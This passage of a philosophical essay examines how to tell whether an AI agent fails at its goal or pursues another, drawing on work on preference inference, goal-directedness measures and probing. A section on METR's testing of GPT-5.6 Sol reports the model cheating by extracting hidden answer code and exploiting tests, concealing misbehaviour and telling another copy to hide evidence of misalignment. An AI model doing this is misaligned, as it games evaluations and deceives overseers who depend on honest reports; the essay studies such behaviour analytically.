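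The philosopher Joseph Raz objects that failing to pursue the means is not enough to show that someone lacks the end, because they would also have to feel no conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay answers that we can have such feelings about things we merely desire, or believe we ought to will. He is right that the smoker's guilt does not prove he still intended to stop, but we can conclude from his smoking the cigarette that he had given up that intention only if we already accept Finlay's account of intention.

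Finlay's argument is less secure for intentions that slip people's minds. We say that people intend things while they are thinking about something else, and a strong emotion can make someone overlook an intention. He concedes that this may look like a genuine violation of the norm. But he suggests that it may be a failure of memory, or that the person did not intend the end at that moment, and he adds that the standard examples of irrationality are not of this kind. A language model that states a goal early in a long task and later acts as though it had not may be a better example than the smoker.

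Finlay and Sinhababu agree more than their conclusions suggest. Finlay accepts calling the smoker "irrational" if that means a fleeting urge overcame his stable desires. He denies only that a command of reason applies here. In his view, anyone who says "ought" is recommending an action relative to some end, which the speaker need not share. For example, someone watching a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun without approving of the murder.

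### Could a further desire supply the rule?

A Humean who wants to keep the instrumental norm might base it on a desire people generally have to take the means to their ends. Anyone who neglected a means would then be acting against that desire. In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), James Dreier argues that this cannot work. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's version of the norm: if you desire something and believe that an action will achieve it, you ought to perform the action.

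The man who wants the persimmon on top of the refrigerator but feels no inclination to fetch it would not be helped by a further desire to take the means to whatever he wants. Fetching the persimmon would then be a means to satisfying that desire too, but he is not motivated to take the means to what he wants, so he would stay where he is. A third desire would help no more than the second. Dreier compares this with Lewis Carroll's story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding a premise that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts each one but still does not draw the conclusion.

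If Dreier is right, Humeans who accept the means-end norm must accept that its authority does not come from a desire. According to Finlay, rationalists argue that once Humeans admit one command of reason that does not depend on desire, they have no principled ground for ruling out others, such as Kant's moral law.

Humeans need not go that far, however, because the regress shows only that an agent needs something besides desires, namely a readiness to be motivated to take the means to its ends. As Jollimore notes, the agent need not have the rule in mind, as long as it is motivated to act as the rule requires. Hume could treat this readiness as a fact about human nature, and the regress does not show that the man with the persimmon ought to have it.

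Finlay thinks that no further desire was needed. Relative to his desire for the persimmon, the man ought to fetch it, because the desire will go unsatisfied if he leaves it there. But this kind of "ought" has authority only over someone who cares about the end, and Finlay accepts that no general rule about means has authority over everyone.

### A policy with no stored goal

Whether a machine can break the norm depends partly on where its goal is. Suppose the machine is a learned policy. Training has made it tend to produce actions that earn reward, but no part of the finished system specifies a goal. At some point in the tower task, it might assign a 70% probability to the command to start building and 30% to the command to take another measurement.

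If we define a policy's goal as whatever its behaviour best serves, the policy cannot fail to pursue its goal. A policy that builds a tower fairly quickly and occasionally takes a second look would count as wanting to do exactly that. The reward used in training does not settle what the policy's goal is, because the reward is the developers' standard, and a policy may fall short of it without failing at any goal of its own.

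But we do not have to treat everything a system tends to do as one of its goals. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on every radio he saw that was off, and could not see how this gave him any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, and points out that being disposed to do something is not the same as valuing it, since people can be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings. Likewise, if a policy usually takes one reading, that does not show that its goal is to take one reading or to be quick.

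Sinhababu's standing desires suggest what else could determine the model's goal. Suppose the model specifies sixteen readings of each block when it writes a measuring procedure in advance, picks the more accurate ruler when it has a choice, and measures again when someone points out that it has not done enough. It rushes only when it can see a nearly finished tower. Its behaviour is then better explained by a goal of building a tall tower, with a lapse in one kind of situation, than by a goal of being quick. The evidence for this goal is still behaviour, but it is separate from the rushing we are criticising, so the model can fail to pursue the goal we attribute to it. If it rushed in half of all situations, it would be much harder to tell which half was the lapse.

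### A planner whose plan is not executed

Suppose a machine has an explicit utility function, a stored formula that assigns a number to each possible outcome. It predicts how likely each outcome is under each of many plans, then selects the plan with the highest expected utility. In the tower task, the utility might be the height of the tower minus a small penalty for each reading. The planner selects a plan with sixteen readings of each block, but the robot arm starts building after one. Korsgaard's second step is false of this machine, because anyone who can read the program can find the formula and the chosen plan without having to work out the goal from what the arm did.

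A machine that fails to achieve its goal is not necessarily irrational. If someone sets a thermostat to twenty degrees and the switch sticks, the room stays cold, but the thermostat is only broken. Finlay makes a similar point about people. Someone who does not know he has lost a limb may still try to move it, and terror can paralyse a person's muscles. These people are not irrational, because they will the means but their bodies do not respond. Likewise, if a robot's planner sent the right commands and its arm did not respond, the planner did everything that a norm about intentions could require.

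The failure may occur earlier, however, if the planner's calculation ranks sixteen readings highest but the planner still sends the command to build. Finlay could say that maximising the formula was not the machine's goal at that moment, because a goal is what steers action and the formula did not steer it. That seems right if no part of the program ever uses the formula, which is then no more a goal than a comment in the code. But if the formula normally controls the machine and failed to do so once, it is more natural to say that the machine still had the goal and did not act on it. Even then, we would not usually call the mismatch weakness of will if a stray electrical fault caused it.

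A Humean who follows Sinhababu would look at what caused the failure. Suppose the formula weighs height against speed, and the sight of a nearly finished tower temporarily increases the weight on speed, so that the planner picks a hasty plan. The planner is then responding to speed, which its stored formula does include, but giving it more weight than the formula does. This is much like Howard and the needle, and it is more than a malfunction because the failure comes from the process that ordinarily produces the machine's choices. The failure would also be predictable, in that the machine would go back to measuring if someone covered the camera.

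Korsgaard would require more. As Wallace (2001) explains her view, choosing an end means committing oneself to a principle about what gives one reasons, and therefore to the necessary means. A planner would come closer to such a commitment if it compared its actions with its plan, treated any mismatch as its own error, and then resumed measuring or revised its goal, which are the two ways of complying with the wide norm. But an autopilot also corrects its course, and Korsgaard could reasonably deny that it has committed itself to anything. For her, the machine would have to accept the rule as its own, and a correction mechanism does not show that it does.

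Many planners cannot revise their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power, believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and cannot change the intention or the belief. He can then comply with the wide norm only by intending to kill his rival. A planner with a fixed utility function is always in a similar position. If it ought to be coherent, it seems that it ought to take whatever means it believes necessary, however harmful, and the wide norm loses its main advantage over the narrow one. Those who agree with Darwall that coherence gives an agent no reason to act can avoid this conclusion by calling the planner incoherent when it neglects the means but denying that it had any reason to take them.

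## Telling a failed pursuit from the pursuit of another goal

If a machine has a stored utility function, we can check its behaviour against that function. Nobody writes one for a language model, so we have to infer its goal, mostly from its behaviour. But an agent that pursues one goal badly can behave exactly like an agent that pursues another goal well. When the model in the tower case measures each block once and then builds, it may be trying to build a tall tower but working hastily, or it may just be trying to finish.

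*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone, however much of it we see, cannot distinguish a failed pursuit of one goal from the pursuit of another. This holds even for a model that measures patiently almost everywhere and rushes only when it sees a nearly finished tower, and so seems to want a tall tower and to have a weakness.

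### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the agent values it. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose the model has read each block once and can now either measure again or build. It builds. At least three pairs fit this choice:

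| Planner | Reward for measuring | Reward for building | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Build |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Build |
| Indifferent: builds whatever the rewards are | 1 | 0 | Build |

With the perfect planner, the model's goal was to build, and it succeeded. With the perverse planner, its goal was to avoid building, and it built because that went against its goal. With the indifferent planner, its goal was to measure, but that goal had no effect on its actions. Because an indifferent planner can be paired with any reward function, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

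More observations would not help us choose among the three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and we can still construct all three. For the perfect planner, for instance, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Seeing the model act patiently on other occasions would therefore only add behavior that all three pairs can also fit.

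Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of two milder problems. First, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, so an observer can't detect it, but this is harmless because the agent's order of preference stays the same. Second, two goals may lead to the same actions in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfect agent in enough environments. Watching more environments doesn't solve the problem if the agent may make mistakes, because its choice in each new one could be another mistake.

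Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's thesis that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what an agent wants is a fact about the agent. But to call one of its actions a mistake, we need a standard for how it should have pursued its goal, and a record of its actions does not include that standard.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

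Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, does not rule out the perverse planner, even though that planner looks contrived. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Given any pair that fits a policy, we can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
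2. Given the policy, we can produce each of the three pairs with very little extra code. An indifferent planner, for example, needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the rewards.
3. So each of the three pairs is about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

In the third pair, they set the reward for everything to zero, which is the simplest choice. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a short operation. If the model in fact wants a tall tower and plans hastily, an almost equally simple account is that it wants a low tower but plans as a hasty model that wanted a tall one would.

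The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0, but only if they already knew the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the three above, at least for a human being, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. The conjecture may be false of a robot that runs a short planning program on a short stored formula, because that program could be the shortest description of its policy. Even then, we could not use simplicity to tell whether the robot had the opposite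 goal and a reversed planner.

### What an observer has to assume

To choose between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the goal that do not come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

Economists who rely on revealed preference assume that agents plan perfectly, so they never find a failure. A weaker assumption is that agents are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose well and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This allows for random mistakes but not habitual ones. If a model rushes every tower, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will tend to conclude that rushing is its goal.

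We can also learn what mistakes look like from agents whose goals we know. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses demonstrations, which may be clumsy or biased, to learn one policy for each goal an agent might have, then checks which policy best predicts the first part of a new agent's behaviour. If people who want tall towers typically rush the last block, then rushing the last block becomes evidence of wanting a tall tower. But the method can only identify goals on a list that someone has supplied.

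### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea a numerical measure. It defines how goal-directed a system is towards a utility function by how well we can predict the system's actions if we assume it is optimising that function.

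"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a measure by which imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed. For every level of success an agent could have, the method considers the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. It then selects the policy that best predicts what the agent does and compares that policy's predictions with pure guesswork. For a single choice among n actions, the score is the average of log q − log(1/n), where q is the probability that the selected policy gave to the action the agent took.

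Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and can go either way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its moves also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

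A mouse that always goes *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and note that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. That would let us choose between the perfect and the perverse planner, but only if we assume that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. The assumption is sensible, but it is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need to add.

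When we don't know an agent's goal, we can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They took the best policy for this grid and made it act at random on one step in ten. It scored 2.4 for the grid's actual reward, but 26.1 for another utility function they found in their search. One likely reason is that the measure is based on the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer, while this agent acted at random just as often beside the cliff. By this measure, an agent built to pursue one goal and sometimes fail looked much more like an agent with another goal.

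The measure also sometimes cannot distinguish means from final goals. If an agent affects a target only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the target. Suppose the model builds towers only to satisfy users, and affects their satisfaction only through the towers. It will then score at least as high for building towers as for satisfying users.

### The missing cheese and the stone

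In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a maze without cheese. No route is better than another for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so staying still is the best it can do, and it seems to count as craving cheese. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

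MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent scores zero for any utility function its decisions cannot affect, and their proof covers the first two cases. If every policy achieves the same expected utility, the most random of them is pure guesswork, which predicts the agent's decisions no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but think the result for the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. Strictly, the proposition is about decisions with no causal route to the utility, and the mouse's moves do have one. But the proof requires only that all policies do equally well, which is also true in the black hole case, so the mouse scores zero.

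Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This is true, but random movement scores zero in any maze, so the mouse's movements are no evidence that it wants cheese.

But a mouse might search such a maze thoroughly because it *believes* there is cheese in it. The mouse wants cheese and is looking for it sensibly, yet it scores zero because the measure depends on what its actions could achieve, not on what it thinks they could achieve. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this when they say that a lack of evidence does not always mean a lack of goal-directedness.

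Their proposition doesn't help with another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections, about how finely to state a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or may just want to stop being hungry. In the cliff experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the highest score their search found stayed above 30. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

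In the tower case, whether the model failed depends on how detailed a goal we attribute to it. Reading each block only once was a poor way to build the tallest tower, but the model did nothing wrong if its goal was to build the tallest tower it could after one reading of each block. Some of these descriptions lead to different predictions, which we can test by offering the mouse another piece of cheese or the model a free second reading. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no such test will ever leave only one description, but they accept that the measures can still be useful in suitable settings.

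### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, where METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

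| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks, and excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Sol's rank also depends on how the cheating is counted. The news site Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, placed Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but below Claude Mythos.

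If Sol's goal was to complete each task within the rules, it failed whenever it cheated, but if its goal was to pass the tests, many of the same runs were skilful successes. METR can choose a scoring rule without deciding which goal Sol had, but we need to know the goal before we can call the runs irrational or incompetent. Neither counting cheating as failure nor counting it as success isolates Sol's ability to program. The first gives Sol no credit for tasks it might have been able to do honestly, while the second gives it the same credit for finding an answer as for working it out.

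Clumsiness doesn't explain the cheating well, since exploits that reveal hidden tests rarely happen by accident. Sol also concealed misbehaviour, both in METR's own observations and in incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, which suggests that it had some information about what it was not supposed to do. But METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol may have had no settled goal of passing tests by any means. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

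### Training, incentives and what a model says

A system's training history can make some goals more likely than others. If developers rewarded a model for short answers, haste is a more plausible goal for it than if they rewarded only accuracy. But a system's goal may differ from the one its developers meant to train. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a simple agent, trained on a game with keys and chests, that came to collect keys for their own sake and neglected to open the chests. The paper gives reasons to doubt that this example is good evidence about advanced systems, one being that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. But Gemma2 27B often chose a worse option even when it could explain which was best.

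We can also change what the model stands to gain. If we tell it that time does not matter and it still stops after one reading, a desire to save time becomes a less likely explanation. If it rushes only when we reward speed, that explanation becomes more likely. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if observers can design the agent's environments and the agent optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new ones. Such an agent never fails at its goal, so these conditions exclude the cases we are discussing. When an agent can fail, we have to judge which explanation requires the fewest unlikely mistakes.

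Experiments of this kind may also mislead us if the model can tell that it is being watched. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of observations may then not be enough to identify the model's goal, because it can behave differently when it is being evaluated. METR found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. We may also be unable to determine an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt study how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in new conditions without knowing its model of the world.

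A model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons towards an answer, is another source of evidence. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against this text, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. What a model writes when nothing rewards it for sounding innocent is better evidence than its answer to a direct question. Even so, in some of OpenAI's incidents the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

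### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show why it can help to look inside an agent. Alice has a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could look inside to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are good or when they are bad. But we would need to be sure that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that.

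Neural networks have no such labels. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for us to identify it from the weights. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the agent, since a mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow.

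Arghal and colleagues more modestly assumed a goal and looked for the model's beliefs about how to reach it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, by having it move to a goal square in grids of 7 to 15 squares a side with varying numbers of walls. The model could see the whole grid. When they hid parts of it, even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, and they could not tell whether it was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

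The model made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was heading for the goal and not following a habit such as going right. It always succeeded in grids where a key opened a door on the way. But it was drawn to the key even when there was no door to open, picking it up in 17% of runs and making 75% of its wrong moves towards it. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the keys look more like a distraction than a rival goal, though these results do not rule out a weak desire for keys.

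Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers, called probes, to work out what was in each square from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes the text. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It was poor at identifying walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers calculated the best move on each decoded map and compared it with the model's move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. In these cases, the model may have been pursuing its goal sensibly with a false belief about where things were, which is the one kind of mistake about means that Hume thought reason could correct.

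Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and sometimes more than one is best. The model's moves also usually fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they had reduced the model's vague sense of position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, more of the model's moves fitted the decoded maps than the real grid, although allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

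It is also unclear whether the model used the map that the probes found. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer, in the part of the text where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. A probe can find information that the model has but does not act on, so an action that fits the decoded map might still have another cause.

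## Separating what a model can do from what it does

Even if we knew that the model in the tower case wanted a tall tower, we would need to know what it was able to do before we could say whether it was irrational to stop measuring. People rarely call someone irrational for missing something they could not have worked out. If a model has to divide sixty blocks into two towers of equal height, there are about 576 quadrillion possible divisions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need eighteen years, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every case. A model that settles for two towers whose heights differ by a millimetre has done nothing foolish, even if a perfect match exists. With five blocks there are only fifteen divisions, so a model that stops after checking two of them is harder to excuse.

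### The best program for the machine

Standard decision theory makes no allowance for this. It tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, however long the calculation takes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. They asked which program is best, given the machine that has to run it. A program l* is bounded optimal if

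l* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), taken over all programs l that can run on M.

Here M is the machine, with its fixed speed and memory. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running program l on M, including any delays. E is the environment, U is the utility function, and V is the expected utility of that behaviour in E. "Argmax" gives the program that makes V largest.

The delays count because the world keeps changing while a program runs. In an automatic mail sorter, one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a program that reads addresses very accurately is worse than a cruder one if the letters have gone past before it decides. Likewise, if the tower had to be standing within ten seconds and each reading took a second, measuring every block once might be the best any program could do. But the actual instructions set no limit on readings, so the same machine could run a better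 program, one that does whatever the model does but measures each block sixteen times.

Bounded optimality excuses an agent only for not computing what its machine cannot compute. The same chips could run a language model with different weights, so a model falls short whenever other weights would have done better. A model that never learned to average noisy readings therefore fails in the same way as one that learned to but didn't do it. Nearly every real system also fails, since nobody knows how to find the best program. A single badly built tower proves little, because the best program for a limited machine may have to get some cases wrong to be quick in others.

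The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy that best balances good results against the time and effort of thinking, given what a brain can do. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it too little. This can be sensible, because each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last one did. The model's haste in measuring the blocks might be defensible for the same reason. When the choice is between a 9.5 cm block and a 10 cm block, taking four readings of each instead of one adds only about 0.06 cm to the average tower and requires six more readings. If the model has even a slight aversion to extra steps, it may be right to stop. But we would need independent evidence of the aversion. Otherwise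 we could excuse any lapse by supposing that the aversion was strong enough, just as an economist can always find preferences to fit Arnold's trips round the spa.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt and colleagues compare a model with itself instead of with the best possible program. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal, and they calculate it as

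goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return at the model's capability − random return).

The return is the total reward, such as the height of the tower, and the random return is what an agent gets by choosing its actions at random. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. It can score 1 on a task it does badly if it does as well as its capabilities allow. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated those capabilities.

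Nobody can directly observe the best return a model is capable of, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from smaller tasks. For the task of building a tall tower, they asked each model only to state the height of one block, after as many readings as it liked, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size when measuring every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of the builder's towers over 10,000 simulations is what the model could achieve if it measured as well in the larger task as it did in the smaller one. For other tasks, in which the model had to divide blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, they separately tested how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it could evaluate them, and whether it could pick the best.

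The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for every number of blocks from three to five. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure. The results on this point are not conclusive.

Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's length did not explain this drop. Most models then built worse towers than they could have. Similarly, GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when the instructions specified which ones to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

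Everitt and colleagues also tested the effect of encouragement and discouragement, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the tall tower. They added a line to the model's instructions telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measuring skill would have allowed.

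A model with a low score may still have goals, because Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard it pursues the goal in the prompt. They point out that people and animals also trade off explicit goals against background ones, such as saving energy. The score can also be too high. If a model is careless even when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its capability, and it will seem to be doing its best in the larger task.

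### Whether a habit can be part of a capability

Suppose a random pair of blocks from a certain set makes a tower of 15 cm on average. A builder who had the model's measuring skill and made full use of it would average 19 cm, and the model's own towers average 17 cm. The model's score is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the height gain over random choice that its skill made possible.

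Someone might object that the model always stops after one reading when there is a tower to build, and that this is as much a fact about it as the size of its measuring errors. If we count this habit as a limit on its capability, its best possible result is 17 cm, and its score becomes (17 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 1, although it has built the same towers. We could instead compare it, as Russell and Subramanian would, with every program its machine can run. If the best of those averaged 19.5 cm, the score would fall to 0.44.

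| What we treat as fixed | Best average tower | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 19.5 cm | 0.44 |
| The machine and the model's measuring skill | 19 cm | 0.50 |
| The machine, the skill, and the habit of stopping early | 17 cm | 1 |

Whether the model failed to use its capabilities therefore depends on what we count as a capability, which the formula doesn't specify. If we treat enough about a system as fixed, it can never fail to do its best. For example, a trained model is a fixed policy, and if we count only what it can do with exactly that policy, it can't do better than it does.

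One reason not to count the model's careless measuring as a lack of ability is that it measures patiently elsewhere. Another is that encouragement changes the habit. Gemini 2.0 Flash took more care over its towers when asked to, so at least some of its carelessness was not an inability. Courts have sometimes reasoned similarly when a defendant pleads an irresistible impulse, asking whether he would have done the same with a policeman beside him, since he was able to hold back if a policeman's presence would have stopped him.

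The case for including the habit in what a model can do is that combining two abilities can be a separate ability. Someone may be able to juggle and to ride a bicycle but not to do both at once, and his failure wouldn't mean he wasn't trying. Perhaps a model can measure patiently and can plan a tower, but cannot keep measuring patiently when it also has to plan the tower. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the larger tasks. This shows that the models knew the order of the steps, but not that they could plan and keep measuring at the same time. We could test this by making the larger task harder to plan without changing the measuring. If the number of readings fell steadily as the planning grew harder, a limited ability to do both would be the better explanation.

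### Calculating one choice and making another

In the tower case, we infer the unused ability from another task, but *LLMs are Greedy Agents* examined a model that had just written down the answer. Gemma2 27B played 64 games, each with 50 choices among options with unknown rewards. Before each choice, it worked through a rule called upper confidence bound, which scores an option by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player tries the option more often. An untried option has an infinite score, so the rule puts untried options first.

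*LLMs are Greedy Agents* calls a choice greedy if it has the highest value among the options already tried, but not among all available options.

| | Greedy choice | Choice the rule recommends | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of calculations were correct, although the top row adds up to 90%. It also gives two figures, 58% and 64%, for the share of choices that were greedy when the calculation was correct. These figures are consistent if 58% is a share of all decisions, since 58.1 is about 64% of 90.3. On that reading, the model followed its correct calculation only about 24% of the time.

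A greedy choice can differ from the rule's choice only while some option remains untried. So in most decisions, the model worked out that it should try a new option, then chose one it had already tried. The calculation was in the same stretch of text as the choice, so we can hardly say that the model no longer had access to the result.

Whether it failed at its goal is less certain. It failed most of the time if the goal was to follow the rule, but if the goal was to collect as much reward as possible in fifty choices, picking the option that has paid best so far is sometimes right. A model can't use anything it learns from the last choice, for instance, but the rule ignores how many choices remain. In games with twenty options, Gemma2 9B and 27B lost less reward over fifty choices than the rule did, which the paper attributes to the shortness of the games. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al.,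 2026) found that models trained to imitate the rule came to outperform it by sticking more to options that had paid well. With ten options, though, Gemma2 lost more reward than the rule did because it explored too little.

### Acting against one's own beliefs

Someone who acts badly may have poor information or may be ignoring good information. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes. They ran gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues had tested, 200 times in a grid where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The runs produced 3,194 decisions. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, whether it believed it had the key, and whether it believed the door was open. They then inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made.

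Suppose the model is 80% sure that it is to the left of the door and 20% sure that it is below it. Moving right is worth 1 if the model is to the left and 0 if it is below, and moving up is worth the reverse. Given the model's beliefs, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has an expected value of 0.2. If it moves up, it loses 0.6 by acting against its beliefs, which is the belief-action gap. Even moving right would have fallen 0.2 short of what it could get if it knew where it was, and this shortfall is the value of perfect information. The two add up to 0.8, the expected regret of moving up.

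Okcu and colleagues calculated both parts at two points. They forced the model to choose a move as soon as it had read the grid, before it could reason, and compared this with the move it made after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values, but its position was harder to decode with probes afterwards. If these estimates are right, most of the regret before reasoning came from the model failing to use information it had, while most of the regret after reasoning came from missing information.

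These estimates are weak, however. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from the same choices they then compared with those values, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Using the inferred values, they correctly predicted 29% of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing randomly among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. So when the model seems to act against its own values, it may sometimes be acting on values the researchers failed to recover. They also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the units in the two columns may not match exactly.

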